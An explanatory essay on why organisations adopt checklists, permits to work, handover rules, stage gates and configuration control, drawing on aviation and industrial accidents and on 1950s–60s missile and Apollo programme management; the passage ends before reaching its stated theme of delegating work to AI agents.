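# Why institutions adopted checklists, stage gates and sign-offs, and what this implies for delegating work to AI agents

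## What is step-gated governance, and what does each part do?

Step-gated governance controls work through ordered steps, checks that people must pass before the next step begins, and a record of who did and approved each step. Few practitioners use the phrase. Pilots talk about checklists and standard operating procedures, chemical plant workers about permits to work, engineers about design reviews and bankers about dual approval, but these all work in much the same way. Railways, hospitals, drug factories and space agencies also use versions of it. Many organisations now want to give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions they choose themselves, usually with software tools. These organisations have to decide how many of these controls the agents need, which depends on what the controls do for people.

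### A valve in a chemical plant

Suppose a valve on a plant's solvent line no longer closes fully. The plant and its people are invented. The rules are real, but some are American and some British, so no actual plant would work under exactly this mixture. The plant has more than 10,000 pounds of the solvent, a flammable liquid, in its process vessels, so it falls under the American rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. Replacing the valve takes eight steps, and the control at each step does at least one of four jobs: it aids memory, coordinates people, forces a decision or leaves evidence.

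An operator first names the valve and describes the fault in a written request. This is mostly for coordination, since the maintenance crew learn of a problem they have not seen, but it also starts the record.

The hazard review comes next. It is a gate, a check that decides whether work may proceed, and it starts with the question of whether the new valve is the same as the old one. The American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, from the procedures for managing change. If the storeroom has an identical valve, the job moves straight on. If it has only a valve in a different alloy, somebody must first set out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time the change needs and who has to authorise it. If someone wrongly answers "same", the job skips all of these requirements.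 This plant also applies separation of duties, a rule that the person who starts an action may not also approve it, so someone other than the engineer who proposed the new alloy must accept it.

A supervisor then issues a permit to work. According to *Why are permit to work systems important?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), ordinary instructions are enough for most jobs, and permits are for riskier work such as cutting into pipes that carry hazardous substances. The permit sets out exactly what the crew will do, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. The supervisor signs to authorise the job, and the fitters sign to show that they understand the risks and precautions. Each signature is a sign-off, a named person's recorded acceptance of responsibility for a step. The permit forces a decision and leaves evidence, but HSE describes it as in effect a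 way for managers, operators and the people doing the job to communicate, and warns that issuing one does not by itself make the job safe.

Operators now isolate the valve by closing and locking the valves on either side, draining and purging the pipe between them, and testing that nothing is getting through. Webb (2022), in *Safe plant reinstatement following intrusive work*, reproduces the eight steps that HSE proposes for any job that opens process equipment, six of which come before the job. The locks force a decision, because someone has to remove them before anything can flow. Several crews may depend on the same locked valve, so Webb recommends a certificate that lists every permit relying on it. This stops the first crew to finish from unlocking the valve while another crew is still working.

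Only then do the fitters change the valve, and what they need at this point is mainly help with memory. A checklist is a short list of items to do or confirm at a fixed moment. Theirs covers the gasket, the bolts and every joint they have disturbed, each of which gets a tag and a line in a register. (Webb describes a 97 kg gas release offshore from a flange that nobody had entered in such a register.)

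Returning the valve to the operators is a transition, a point where work changes its state, its stage or the person responsible for it. It is also a handoff, a transition in which responsibility and information pass from one person or system to another. In Webb's version, the fitters certify that they have finished, and an operations technician visits the site and takes back control of the equipment if the technician agrees. This coordinates two groups who might otherwise each assume that the other was looking after the pipe, and it requires one named person to accept or refuse the equipment.

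The restart check is both a memory aid and a decision point. Technicians fill the line with nitrogen, typically to 90 or 95 per cent of the pressure at which the relief valve opens, and put soap solution on the joints. A continuous stream of bubbles marks a leak. They remove the locks and walk the line, looking for anything still in its maintenance position, such as a closed valve that should be open or a bypassed safety trip. If the valve is made of a new alloy, the plant's file on its materials changes, and the Code of Federal Regulations then requires a pre-startup safety review. Before any hazardous chemical enters, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place and that the operators have been trained. A gate can still let through an error it was meant to catch, which is called an escaped error. For example, a fitter who sees bubbles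 may just tighten the bolts, and Webb points out that this can hide a fault that reappears in service.

The last step is to file the papers. For each inspection or test of process equipment, the American rule requires a record of the date, the name of the person who did it, the equipment's serial number, a description of the test and the result. The request, review, permit, certificates and test results together form an audit trail, from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what and when. Filing provides evidence and does little else, and some papers matter more as evidence than others. An American employer must keep hazard analyses for the life of the process, but a welding permit only until the welding ends. British inspectors are stricter about permits. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* has them check whether a site keeps all its permits on file.

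A stage gate is a point between phases of a project at which someone decides whether to continue, revise or stop. The valve job is too small to have one, but the plant would meet one if it were building a new unit and its managers had to decide, once the design was finished, whether to pay for construction. Overhead is the time, money and attention that a control uses without a matching reduction in harm or gain in evidence. The valve job may well have some. A further signature from a manager who never leaves the office would probably count.

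### One form, several jobs

The permit already did more than one job, as its layout shows. The outline form from HSENI, the safety regulator in Northern Ireland, has a line for protective equipment, which serves as a memory aid. An authorised person then signs that precautions such as isolation are in place, which is a decision. The person accepting the job signs that all the workers have had the hazards explained to them, which is coordination. If the job runs into another shift, new signatures confirm that the plant remains safe and that the new crew know how far the job has got. The form ends with the hand-back, and once filed it also serves as evidence.

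Cockpit checklists are a smaller example of the same bundling. American regulations require airlines to give crews a check procedure so that they don't have to rely on memory, but checklists serve other purposes too. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, lists eight objectives. The right-hand column below sorts them by the four jobs, which the study itself does not do.

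| Objective of a cockpit checklist | Job |
|---|---|
| Help the pilot recall how to set up the aircraft | Memory |
| Give a standard basis for verifying the set-up, whatever the crew's mental or physical state | Memory |
| Put hand and eye movements along the panels in a convenient order | Memory |
| Provide a sequence that fits demands inside and outside the cockpit | Coordination |
| Let crew members check one another | Coordination |
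| Keep the whole crew informed, as a team | Coordination |
| Settle each person's duties and spread the workload | Coordination |
| Give managers and regulators quality control over the pilots | Evidence, but weakly |

No row is a decision to stop. The last row is also odd, because a paper card doesn't record which items are complete, so neither the pilot nor an inspector a week later can tell from it. Managers and regulators exert control mostly beforehand, by approving what goes on the list.

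Degani and Wiener thought the checklist had grown from a memory aid into "a task by itself", with its own advantages and disadvantages. They added another objective that designers often overlook: crews should see the point of the list and not regard it as a nuisance. A checklist also specifies less than a procedure does. In a later report, *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (1994), they held that a procedure specifies what the task is, when it is done, who does it, how it is done, in what sequence of actions, and what feedback shows the result. A card that reads "flaps" followed by a number leaves most of that to training.

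### Blocking gates, advisory gates and second pairs of eyes

A gate is blocking if work cannot continue until it is passed, and advisory if work can. The wording of a rule does not determine which kind a gate is. A fitter can physically start on a pipe without a permit, so the permit blocks work only to the extent that supervisors turn away people who don't have one. HSE's page for its assessors lists unauthorised staff performing permit functions and crews ignoring the permit's terms among the ways major hazards arise. A padlock on a valve depends much less on people's willingness to enforce the rule.

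Software can turn a reminder into a block. Most of the electronic checklists that Degani and Wiener reviewed in 1990 would not let a pilot go on to the next list until the pilot had dealt with every skipped item. One company's device did allow it and erased the skipped items from memory, so the crew lost the reminder as well as the block. Even the stricter devices were only displays, so they could hold back the next list but could not keep the aircraft on the ground.

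Who makes a check matters as much as whether it can stop the work. In the method airlines call challenge-response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out each item, both verify it, and the other calls out its status. Degani and Wiener distinguish two safeguards in this method. The list backs up the earlier set-up (configuration redundancy), and the pilots back each other up (mutual redundancy). The alternative is a do-list, where one pilot reads out each item and the other carries it out. This still involves two people, but they use the list to do the work rather than to check work already done. If something interrupts the sequence, a missed item can easily go unnoticed.

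A check by someone else can also disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. One airline wanted its captains at the cockpit door to say goodbye to passengers, so the first officer had to do most of the shutdown checklist alone, although the items on it had not changed. Having a colleague present doesn't guarantee a second check either. Degani and Wiener cite a 1987 study of crew-related factors in 93 accidents that destroyed jet airliners, in which inadequate cross-checking by the second crew member accounted for 26 per cent.

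### Other ways to control work

One alternative to gates is to trust trained judgement. Degani and Wiener surveyed an airline that called its philosophy "wide road" and gave pilots great discretion. First officers there could call for a rejected takeoff, a decision that most carriers reserve for the captain. Unlike a list, judgement still works when nobody has foreseen the situation. When a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulics near Sioux City, there was no procedure for controlling the aircraft. The crew improvised, and well over half the passengers survived the crash landing. Degani and Wiener drew the lesson that managers can impose too many procedures and waste the intelligence of the person on the spot.

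The researchers were equally clear that gating never replaces trust, because managers cannot be certain that a crew will set up an aircraft properly and must rely on training, experience and discipline. Some managers tried to get that certainty from the checklist itself. One airline's checklists for the DC-9-50, a short- and medium-range aircraft, had 81 items from engine start to takeoff, and its pilots told the researchers they worried about poor checklist discipline on short flights.

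Direct supervision is the oldest alternative. A foreman stands beside the fitter and corrects a crooked gasket on the spot, without a form. This takes a lot of the foreman's time, because watching takes about as long as working. Degani and Wiener, for example, spent about 140 flight hours observing 42 crews. Direct supervision also leaves no record for anyone who was not there.

The plant could instead pay by results, with a bonus for a contractor whose valves stay tight and a penalty for one whose valves leak. This leaves the method to the people who know it best and needs little paperwork. It suits work whose results appear soon, can be clearly traced to one party and do no unbearable damage when they are bad. If a gasket fails after eighteen months on a line that other crews have since opened, it is hard to justify penalising the original contractor, and if the leak starts a fire, a fine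 won't reverse the damage. Organisations mix all of these approaches with gates, so the practical choice is usually how much to use each.

### Three reasons for gates, and a rival

The first proposed reason is that failures recur at transitions. The people who repair a pipe and the people who run it each know its condition, but that knowledge can get lost between them. UK offshore operators reported 5,187 hydrocarbon releases between October 1992 and December 2020, and Webb finds that 811 of them, or 15.6 per cent, involved reinstatement or start-up. From 2016 to 2020 the share was 7.2 per cent. Webb considers these phases especially risky because they take up so little of an installation's life. This is plausible, but Webb gives no operating hours to compare with the counts. If this reason is right, gates should be most common where work changes hands or state, in small firms as well as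 large ones.

Institutions may also adopt formal controls because they have too much work to supervise directly. A superintendent can watch two crews, but one with forty permits to issue at the start of a shift has to rely on written checks. If so, organisations should adopt formal controls as they grow, whatever their accident record. Issuing permits can then become a bottleneck, and HSE advises sites to spread permits out or provide more authorisers at busy times.

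The third reason is that regulators, insurers, courts and customers were not present when the work was done, so they need evidence from those who were. The American chemical rule requires employers to certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their own compliance. Where outsiders drive adoption, one would expect records to be fuller than the workers themselves need.

The rival explanation is that institutions copied controls from respected neighbours to look responsible, whether or not the controls reduced harm. If so, we would expect to find similar controls in places with quite different hazards, and little interest in whether they work. US Air Service aircraft carried checklists by 1920, yet when Degani and Wiener searched American and Western European databases seventy years later, they found hardly any research on how to design or use one. The lack of research is consistent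 with copying, but it could also mean that the value of checklists seemed too obvious to test.

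## Which accidents led to checklists, permits and handover rules?

If failures recur at transitions, accidents should bunch around them, and in aviation they do. Degani and Wiener give a Boeing figure from 1988: takeoff, approach and landing took up 27 per cent of the average flight but accounted for 76.3 per cent of hull losses, the accidents that leave an aircraft beyond repair. Hour for hour, that makes these phases almost nine times as dangerous as the rest of the flight. The bunching has lasted. In Boeing's accident summaries from the late 2010s, final approach and landing took about 4 per cent of a 90-minute flight and accounted for roughly half of all fatal accidents. (Those summaries count different accidents and different phases, so the two figures don't give a trend.)

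The percentage of accidents that happen near the ground can't show that missed steps caused them, because an aircraft there has little height or time to recover from any fault, including those unrelated to procedure. Individual accidents are better evidence of how a step gets missed. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the best-known ones are famous partly for the rules that followed them. Some involved a machine whose settings had to change, and others involved a change in its design or in the people looking after it.

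### Changes of configuration

Pilots must change an aircraft's settings, which they call its configuration, between parking, taxiing and taking off. The most famous failure to do so happened at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935, when Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off with its elevator locked. The elevator is the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, and the lock holds it still on the ground. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled at about 300 feet and crashed. The Army pilot, Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries.

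The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935) reproduces the investigating officers' findings. They worked out the lock's position by elimination. The aircraft could not have left the ground with the locking pin in a "down" hole, and Hill could not have got into his seat with it in the highest "up" hole. That left the first "up" hole, where the takeoff run would feel normal but the nose would then rise harder as the aircraft gained speed. The officers did not determine why the lock was on. Nobody may have tried to release it, the pilot may have pressed the handle only partway, or the mechanism may have stuck. A card with the item "release lock" might have helped only in the first case, while moving the controls and watching the elevator respond would probably have caught all three.

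The B-17 clearly prompted American military aviators to adopt checklists. This crash probably did too, but that is an inference from the order of events. In the popular story, the crash produced the first checklist, and MOAA's *Model 299*, an article from an association of American military officers, credits the investigating board with recommending it. The findings that the museum prints contain no recommendation and do not mention a checklist. *The Checklist* (2013), by the aviation historian Walter Boyne in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits Air Corps personnel, who drew up lists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing to prevent a repeat of the accident. Bohn's *Not Flying by the Book* (2013) dates the aviators' standard procedures and checklists to 1937 and attributes them to the difficulty of flying the B-17, which had retractable landing gear, turbochargers, hydraulics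 and other systems new to most pilots.

People had written such things down before. Boyne found Army regulations from 1911 that required the pilot and the mechanic to inspect the aircraft independently before every flight. He regards a British squadron's "Hints on the Bristol Fighter", from March 1918, as the closest precursor to the modern checklist.

The 1920 Air Service checklist that Degani and Wiener cite is a weaker candidate, and it is doubtful that aircraft carried it. They say it was on the aircraft and warned pilots not to trust any altitude instrument, but their reference is to a newsletter called "General rules to be observed at all U.S. flying fields". *Regulations For The Operation of Aircraft*, a later transcription on the Federation of American Scientists website, has 25 rules dated January 1920. One is the warning about altitude instruments. Others forbid pilots to wear spurs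 while flying and tell them to keep a handkerchief handy for their goggles. This may not be the same document, since Boyne dates the "General Rules" to 1919 and counts 33 items, and the transcription gives no source. Both look like standing orders for an airfield, which pilots would learn rather than read out before takeoff.

The crash did not produce the first checklist, and 1920 is not a good date for it either. After 1935, the use of paper lists in the cockpit, each for a particular moment in the flight, spread slowly. Royal Air Force pilots still had to learn their drills by heart in 1937. According to Bohn, only the American bomber forces had fully adopted the new way of flying by the end of the Second World War, and the US Navy, which had helped to invent it, took until the late 1960s. Experienced pilots everywhere resisted it. Their resistance and the slow adoption suggest that the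 crash did not settle the matter.

The link between accident and recommendation is much firmer for Pan Am Flight 799, a Boeing 707 carrying cargo and mail to Vietnam. On 26 December 1968 it took off from Elmendorf Air Force Base in Anchorage with its flaps up and crashed, killing the three crew members. Flaps are panels on the back of the wing that extend to give more lift at low speed. The crew had reached the flaps item on the taxi checklist, and the cockpit voice recorder picked up someone calling out "wing flaps". The captain then told the first officer that he had raised them, and the first officer answered, "let's not forget them". The later pre-takeoff checklist had no item to remind them of the flaps.

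The crew were also in a hurry. Controllers had extended the flight's departure deadline six times, and missing the last one, at 6:15 a.m., would have delayed them by about 45 minutes. While the aircraft taxied, the first officer negotiated over the deadline, the flight engineer calculated fuel burn and the captain steered along a slippery taxiway. A warning horn should have sounded when they applied power, but it didn't. In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1969), the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed a combination of an inadequate checklist and procedures, a warning system that was unreliable in cold weather, poor control over the manufacturer's service bulletins, and the stress of the deadline.

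Investigators named the checklist as part of the cause, and the board then recommended a review of airline checklists so that each one would remind the crew of every critical item immediately before takeoff. A check only establishes the position of the flaps at the moment the crew make it, and someone can move the lever afterwards, so the check should come as late as possible.

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed at Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people aboard and two on the ground. It too had taken off without its flaps extended, and also without its slats, which do a similar job on the front edge of the wing. This time the crew never did the taxi checklist. According to *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, an account from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, they were busy with legitimate work. The wind had shifted and the tower was changing runways. The captain missed a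 turn. A controller gave them a new route and a windshear warning, and the first officer had to look up whether the aircraft was light enough for the new runway (it was). The takeoff warning failed again, because it had no electrical power. The NTSB could not determine whether someone had opened its circuit breaker, the breaker had tripped unnoticed, or it had looked closed while passing no current. It did conclude that the probable cause of the crash was the crew's failure to use the checklist.

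The NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* asked the FAA to investigate the reliability of circuit breakers and to have the warning system's existing failure light modified. It also recommended research into whether any way of presenting a checklist made crews perform better. Degani and Wiener complain that the board reached this question only after a major accident, 18 years after Anchorage. The FAA responded by telling its inspectors to review airlines' checklists. In a separate circular, it asked for smaller operators' checklists to be in "clear, concise, and legible form", but did not explain what that meant.

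A year later, on 31 August 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, also took off without its flaps or slats extended. It crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth, and 14 people died. Its crew did read the checklist, but the first officer answered the flap item with the correct setting although the flaps were up. The NTSB gave misuse of a checklist as a probable cause of three accidents in 15 months: these two and the crash of a commuter aircraft whose crew had not set full takeoff power.

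On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck as the ship picked up speed, and it capsized just outside the harbour, killing at least 188 people. The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun had been near them but did not think closing them was part of his job. The chief officer believed the assistant bosun was on his way. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Nobody had reported a problem, so the company's standing orders allowed him to assume the ship was ready for sea.

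Degani and Wiener quote a memo in which an operations manager at Zeebrugge told staff to put pressure on the first officer if he was too slow, because ships should leave 15 minutes early. The company's ships had sailed with their doors open before. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation into the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, faulted the management as well as the crew. The disaster led directly to international rules requiring lights on the bridge to show whether such doors were shut. It also contributed to the International Safety Management Code, which became compulsory for passenger ships in 1998, but that link is less direct because the code covers the whole management of a shipping company and other accidents happened in between.

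### Changes of people

On Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform that Occidental operated, one shift had gone off duty before anyone needed to know what it had done, whereas the people who needed to talk to each other on the *Herald* were on duty at the same time.

On 6 July 1988 the day shift took one of two condensate pumps, pump A, out of service for maintenance. Condensate is a light, very flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. Contractors had also removed pump A's pressure safety valve for testing. They could not refit it by the end of the day, so they bolted a metal disc, called a blank flange, over the open pipe. Each job had its own permit, and neither referred to the other. The contractors' supervisor suspended the valve permit for the night, and suspended permits went to the safety office, not the control room. At the shift handover, the night crew heard that pump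 A was down for maintenance but not that its safety valve was missing.

At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped and would not restart. Without a pump, the platform would soon lose its main power supply. The night crew knew maintenance on pump A had barely begun, so putting it back into service seemed reasonable. Shortly before 10 p.m. condensate escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed spread to the large gas pipelines connecting the platform to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

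Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the leak most probably came from the blank flange after someone tried to start pump A. He based this on witnesses, the sequence of gas alarms and experiments, without having the flange itself. The evidence about the permits was more direct, as survivors said workers routinely departed from the written procedure. For example, supervisors would leave a permit on a desk at the end of a shift without speaking to the operators. A rigger's death on the platform ten months earlier had already exposed problems with both permits and handovers.

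Piper Alpha already had permits to work, so the accident changed the standard they had to meet rather than introducing them. Cullen recommended that permit systems include locks and tags on the valves that isolate equipment, and that operators display current permits and isolations where the people running the process could see at once which equipment was unavailable. The display addresses what went wrong on Piper Alpha, because it would have shown the night crew the valve job next to the pump job. Webb's certificate for shared isolations responds to a similar problem, though it is only an inference that it came from Piper Alpha.

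Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted every one. The most far-reaching was the safety case, a document in which an operator must show the regulator that it has its major hazards under control. Regulations made safety cases compulsory in 1992.

Guidance on the handover itself took longer. In 1996 Ronny Lardner reviewed the research for HSE, drawing on Piper Alpha among other accidents. He favoured face-to-face handovers with a written log in front of both people, and more time when maintenance has carried over from one shift to the next. The advice is sensible and fits what happened on the platform, but the inquiry established only that information was lost, not that a better form of handover would have preserved it. Finding that out would take trials like those hospitals have since run.

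### Changes of design

Nypro's chemical works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, passed hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through a row of six reactors. In March 1974 staff found a long crack in the fifth. Managers decided to remove that reactor and keep production going by connecting the fourth directly to the sixth.

The reactor openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed a bend at each end of its sloping middle section. Flexible bellows joined it to the reactors, and scaffolding held it up. The only drawing was full-size, in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff calculated that the pipe was wide enough for the flow and would withstand the pressure if it were straight. Nobody calculated the forces that pressure would put on a bent pipe between two sets of bellows,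 although those forces tend to twist the pipe out of line. Nobody tested it up to the pressure at which the safety valves would open. The post of works engineer was vacant, and none of those involved had the training to notice these omissions.

The bypass held for about two months. It gave way on 1 June 1974, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people on the site. It was a Saturday, and far more people would have been in the offices on a weekday.

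The missing step at Flixborough was a design review, and unlike in the other accidents, nobody forgot it. The people who built the bypass saw it as a plumbing job that would get the plant running again, so they saw nothing to review. A reminder to "complete the design review" would not have helped much unless something had first made them recognise the bypass as a new design.

The Court of Inquiry found in 1975 that the bypass had failed because its design was inadequate. Some engineers have argued ever since that another, smaller pipe broke first or that some other event set off the failure, but nobody seriously defends Nypro's design of the bypass. The court concluded that companies should design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standard as the original plant.

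This principle is now known as management of change, and the American chemical rule from the valve example is one version of it. A bent 20-inch pipe in place of a reactor is plainly not a "replacement in kind", so under that rule the bypass would have needed the same review as the valve in a different alloy. Flixborough very likely influenced the rule, because it had become the standard example of an unmanaged change by the time the American regulator issued the rule in 1992. But that was 18 years after Flixborough and followed several other disasters, including the toxic gas release at Bhopal in 1984 and an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989. The rule also covers much more than modifications. British accounts sometimes say that Flixborough led to the Health and Safety at Work Act, which became law within weeks of the explosion, but Parliament was already considering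 that bill when the pipe failed.

### Why competent people leave out a step

Most of the people in these accidents were experienced, and several had the missing step in mind at some point. The first officer at Anchorage mentioned it aloud, intending to do it later. Psychologists call the ability to carry out such intentions prospective memory. It works best when something in the surroundings prompts the action at the right moment.

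*Checklists* (Pope, 1991) follows Degani and Wiener in explaining the Detroit accident by the cues that pilots use to start a checklist. These cues are events, such as the cabin doors closing or the aircraft reaching the line before the runway. Airline pilots told the NTSB that they usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of leaving the ramp. By the time the Detroit crew had dealt with the radio calls and the new runway, they were in a part of the airport that they did not associate with starting that list, so nothing around them suggested that they still had to do it. This account is convincing, but it relies on guesses about what the pilots were thinking. The recorder shows that they were interrupted and that they did not run the checklist.

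A person who does look may still see a machine that appears ready when it isn't. On earlier aircraft, ground crews locked the control surfaces with a piece of wood that carried a conspicuous red streamer. The Model 299 had locks inside the structure, according to a recollection in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* that is apparently by the co-pilot, Donald Putt. He also recalled that neither he nor Hill had released them. An engine manufacturer's representative had run up the engines with the controls locked, so the pilots took over an aircraft with its engines already tested and nothing visibly wrong. At Detroit the crew had entered the right flap setting, 11 degrees, into the computer that calculates the trim for takeoff, so one display showed the correct number while the flaps were up. The warning horn had no power, so the crew heard the same silence they would have heard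 if nothing had been wrong. On Piper Alpha the blank flange was high above the pump, out of view of anyone starting it.

Pilots can misread a control in plain view because they expect it to be set correctly. Many told Degani and Wiener that they had at some time looked at an item in the wrong position, seen it as right and answered accordingly. Pope gives their example of a pilot who reads a flap lever at zero as five because it has always been at five at that point in the list. This is one reason Degani and Wiener advise pilots to touch a control as they check it.

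When two parties share a task, each may believe that the other has done it. The chief officer of the *Herald* relied on the assistant bosun, and the captain relied on them both. On Piper Alpha, the contractors could assume that the operators would learn what they needed from the permit, and the operators could assume that they would have heard about anything important. Adding another responsible person doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because each person then has one more colleague to rely on. It helps more to require confirmation that a task is done than to treat silence as a sign that all is well. If a captain may not sail until someone reports that the bow doors are shut, a crew member who sleeps through the job delays the ship instead of letting it leave with its doors open.

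## Why are large projects divided into stages with a decision between them?

In a large project, people start building on a decision long before anyone can be sure it was right. Dividing the work into stages limits how much they can build and spend before someone checks it. The US Air Force gave this idea an unusually good test in the 1950s, when it overlapped the stages of its missile programmes to save time.

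### Doing everything at once

Between the world wars, the Army Air Corps bought aircraft one step at a time. A manufacturer built a prototype, and the Air Corps tested it and asked for changes. The manufacturer then built a second prototype to production standard, which the Air Corps also tested before ordering aircraft in quantity. The historian Stephen Johnson writes in *The Secret of Apollo* that nobody hurried under this "fly before you buy" approach, and that money was a tighter constraint than time.

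Bernard Schriever, the general who took over the Air Force's long-range missile programme in 1954, thought the country could not wait that long while the Soviet Union built missiles of its own. He had contractors design, test and manufacture the missiles while other people built the bases and trained the crews, an approach he called concurrency. His civilian ally Trevor Gardner said of the policy, "We have to buy time with money." Schriever also reduced the number of people who could delay him. In 1955 he showed his superiors that missile test facilities needed 38 approvals or concurrences, and the Pentagon agreed to send all missile decisions through one committee, which reviewed one plan a year. By 1958 the lead time for industrial facilities had fallen from 251 days to 43.

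The missiles were developed quickly and often failed. Johnson (2002) reports in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* that Atlas, the first of them, succeeded in three of its first eight test flights and did about as well in the next two series. Atlas D, the first operational version, succeeded 68 per cent of the time. In 1960 an Atlas and then a Titan blew up at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, each destroying its test facilities. The Air Force told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 per cent reliable, while one of Schriever's deputies put the figure at 56 per cent.

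Concurrency made each fault more expensive to fix. If engineers found a mistake in one component, they might also have to change the factory tooling, the missiles already built, the launch bases and the crews' training. Contractors scrapped tooling and rebuilt bases. In six missile projects that RAND studied, costs overran by more than a factor of four and schedules slipped by over half. Concurrency was only part of the cause, because missiles were also the newest technology the Air Force was buying, and its other projects overran by at least 70 per cent on average.

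Missile programmes also lacked test pilots, who report an aircraft's faults because they want to stay alive, and each missile flew only once. Charles Terhune, who had been Schriever's technical director, saw a "tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up" among the people working on missiles. Schriever's engineering advisers calculated that a missile would need to succeed in 90 per cent of test flights to have an even chance in war, so each of its main subsystems could fail only 2 or 3 per cent of the time. The programmes could never afford enough flights to prove that, so they had to find the faults on the ground.

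### Configuration control

Some of the failures happened because contractors and launch crews, rushing to fix problems, had altered missiles without recording the changes, so the missile on the pad no longer matched its drawings. More engineering talent would not have prevented this. The remedy was configuration control, a procedure that ties every change in the design to a change in the hardware and keeps a record of both. Boeing already used a version of it for its aircraft, and the Air Force began using it on a new missile, Minuteman, in the autumn of 1959.

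Suppose an engineer wants to raise the voltage of a power supply from 5 volts to 7. Every component that draws on that supply must change too. The engineer submits the change to a board of representatives from each affected organisation, who work out what else it would alter. The engineer must also estimate its cost and how long it will delay the project. If the board approves, the government amends the contract and pays. If the board refuses and the contractor makes the change anyway, the contractor pays. The board coordinates people, forces a decision and leaves evidence, much as the permit to work does in a chemical plant.

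Minuteman came in on time and within budget, but it also burned solid fuel, which eliminated the pumps and leaks that had caused trouble in earlier missiles. Atlas, Titan and Thor are a better test of configuration control because they kept their liquid fuel. From the mid-1960s, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time as satellite launchers, though harsher component testing, better training and years of practice also contributed to this record. Johnson attributes four of the 13 failures in the Atlas D series to personnel errors, five to random faults in parts, two to engine problems and two to design flaws, so a better design review would have prevented few of them.

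The Air Force kept much of the overlap instead of going back to building one prototype at a time, but it required approval for changes. Looking back in 1962, Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis said of concurrency, as the overlap was called, that "it requires MORE formality, not LESS".

### From missiles to the Moon

By then NASA had money troubles too. Landis reports in *50 years after the Eagle landed* that the contract for the Mercury capsule, which carried the first American astronauts, had risen from $19 million to $143 million. George Mueller, who took charge of human spaceflight at NASA in 1963, asked the Air Force for Samuel Phillips, the officer who had run Minuteman. Phillips asked for Air Force officers to fill 55 posts, and those who came worked mainly in project control and configuration management. His January 1965 development plan for Apollo, described in American Spacecraft's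 *Searching for Order*, set out how to evaluate proposed changes and carry out approved ones. Lichtgarn, reviewing *The Secret of Apollo*, notes that even the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun asked for "a little more flexibility".

The controls still allowed a bold decision. In 1968 the lunar module was late, and Phillips backed a colleague's idea of sending Apollo 8 around the Moon without it. James Webb, NASA's administrator, thought this put the whole programme at risk, but he agreed on condition that Apollo 7, which had not yet flown, succeeded. This was a simple stage gate, because the result of one stage decided whether the next would happen.

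The controls did not prevent the fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts in their capsule during a ground test. Congress searched hard for a fault in Phillips's management system and found none. NASA had underestimated the danger of filling the capsule with pure oxygen, and a change board has little reason to look at a hazard that was in the design from the start. The controls also did not keep down Apollo's estimated cost, which rose from $12 billion in 1963 to almost $20 billion in 1969.

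### What the European failure can show

Several European governments formed the European Space Vehicle Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a rocket called Europa, with a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third. Each government placed its own contracts, and ELDO's central staff could not award contracts or direct the engineering. Member states were also reluctant to share the data needed to fit the stages together.

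The British stage flew well by itself. Johnson found that every flight with more than one stage failed, and that all but one of these failures were caused by trouble at an interface, a boundary where two components have to work together. When the Germans and Italians first connected their parts of the rocket, the connecting rings had different diameters. On another occasion, the electrical systems of the British and French stages interfered with each other during separation. The last rocket, Europa 2, exploded two and a half minutes after takeoff in November 1971. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the individual parts and blamed how they had been joined, according to Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang*.

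These failures fit the idea that errors recur at transitions. Someone with authority over both drawings would very likely have noticed that the two rings were different sizes. But the comparison with Apollo can't show how much the American controls contributed, because NASA also had a presidential deadline, a single government behind it, far more money and the power to direct its contractors. ELDO tried some American methods but lacked the authority to apply them consistently. If seven governments can ignore a change board's decisions, the board is at best an advisory gate. Johnson also chose to compare a famous success with a famous failure, which sharpens the contrast.

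Comparisons within one place are more informative, and NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* summarises two from the same book. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California learned from its troubled Ranger and Surveyor Moon probes that it needed to strengthen project management, control changes more tightly and freeze designs step by step. Its Mariner planetary probes then did very well. In Europe, a sister organisation to ELDO borrowed NASA's practices and produced a series of working scientific satellites. The later engineers also had more experience, so even these cases don't isolate the effect of the controls, but differences in nationality or talent can't explain the successes.

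### Approving one phase at a time

Configuration control governs changes to a design after an organisation has decided to build it. In 1961 the Pentagon reconsidered how it made that decision. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted control over spending, and his deputy research director, John Rubel, proposed that contractors first produce a preliminary design with a cost estimate. Until then, winning the contract for a preliminary design had in practice meant winning the whole programme. Under Rubel's rule, McNamara would decide whether to continue only after seeing the results.

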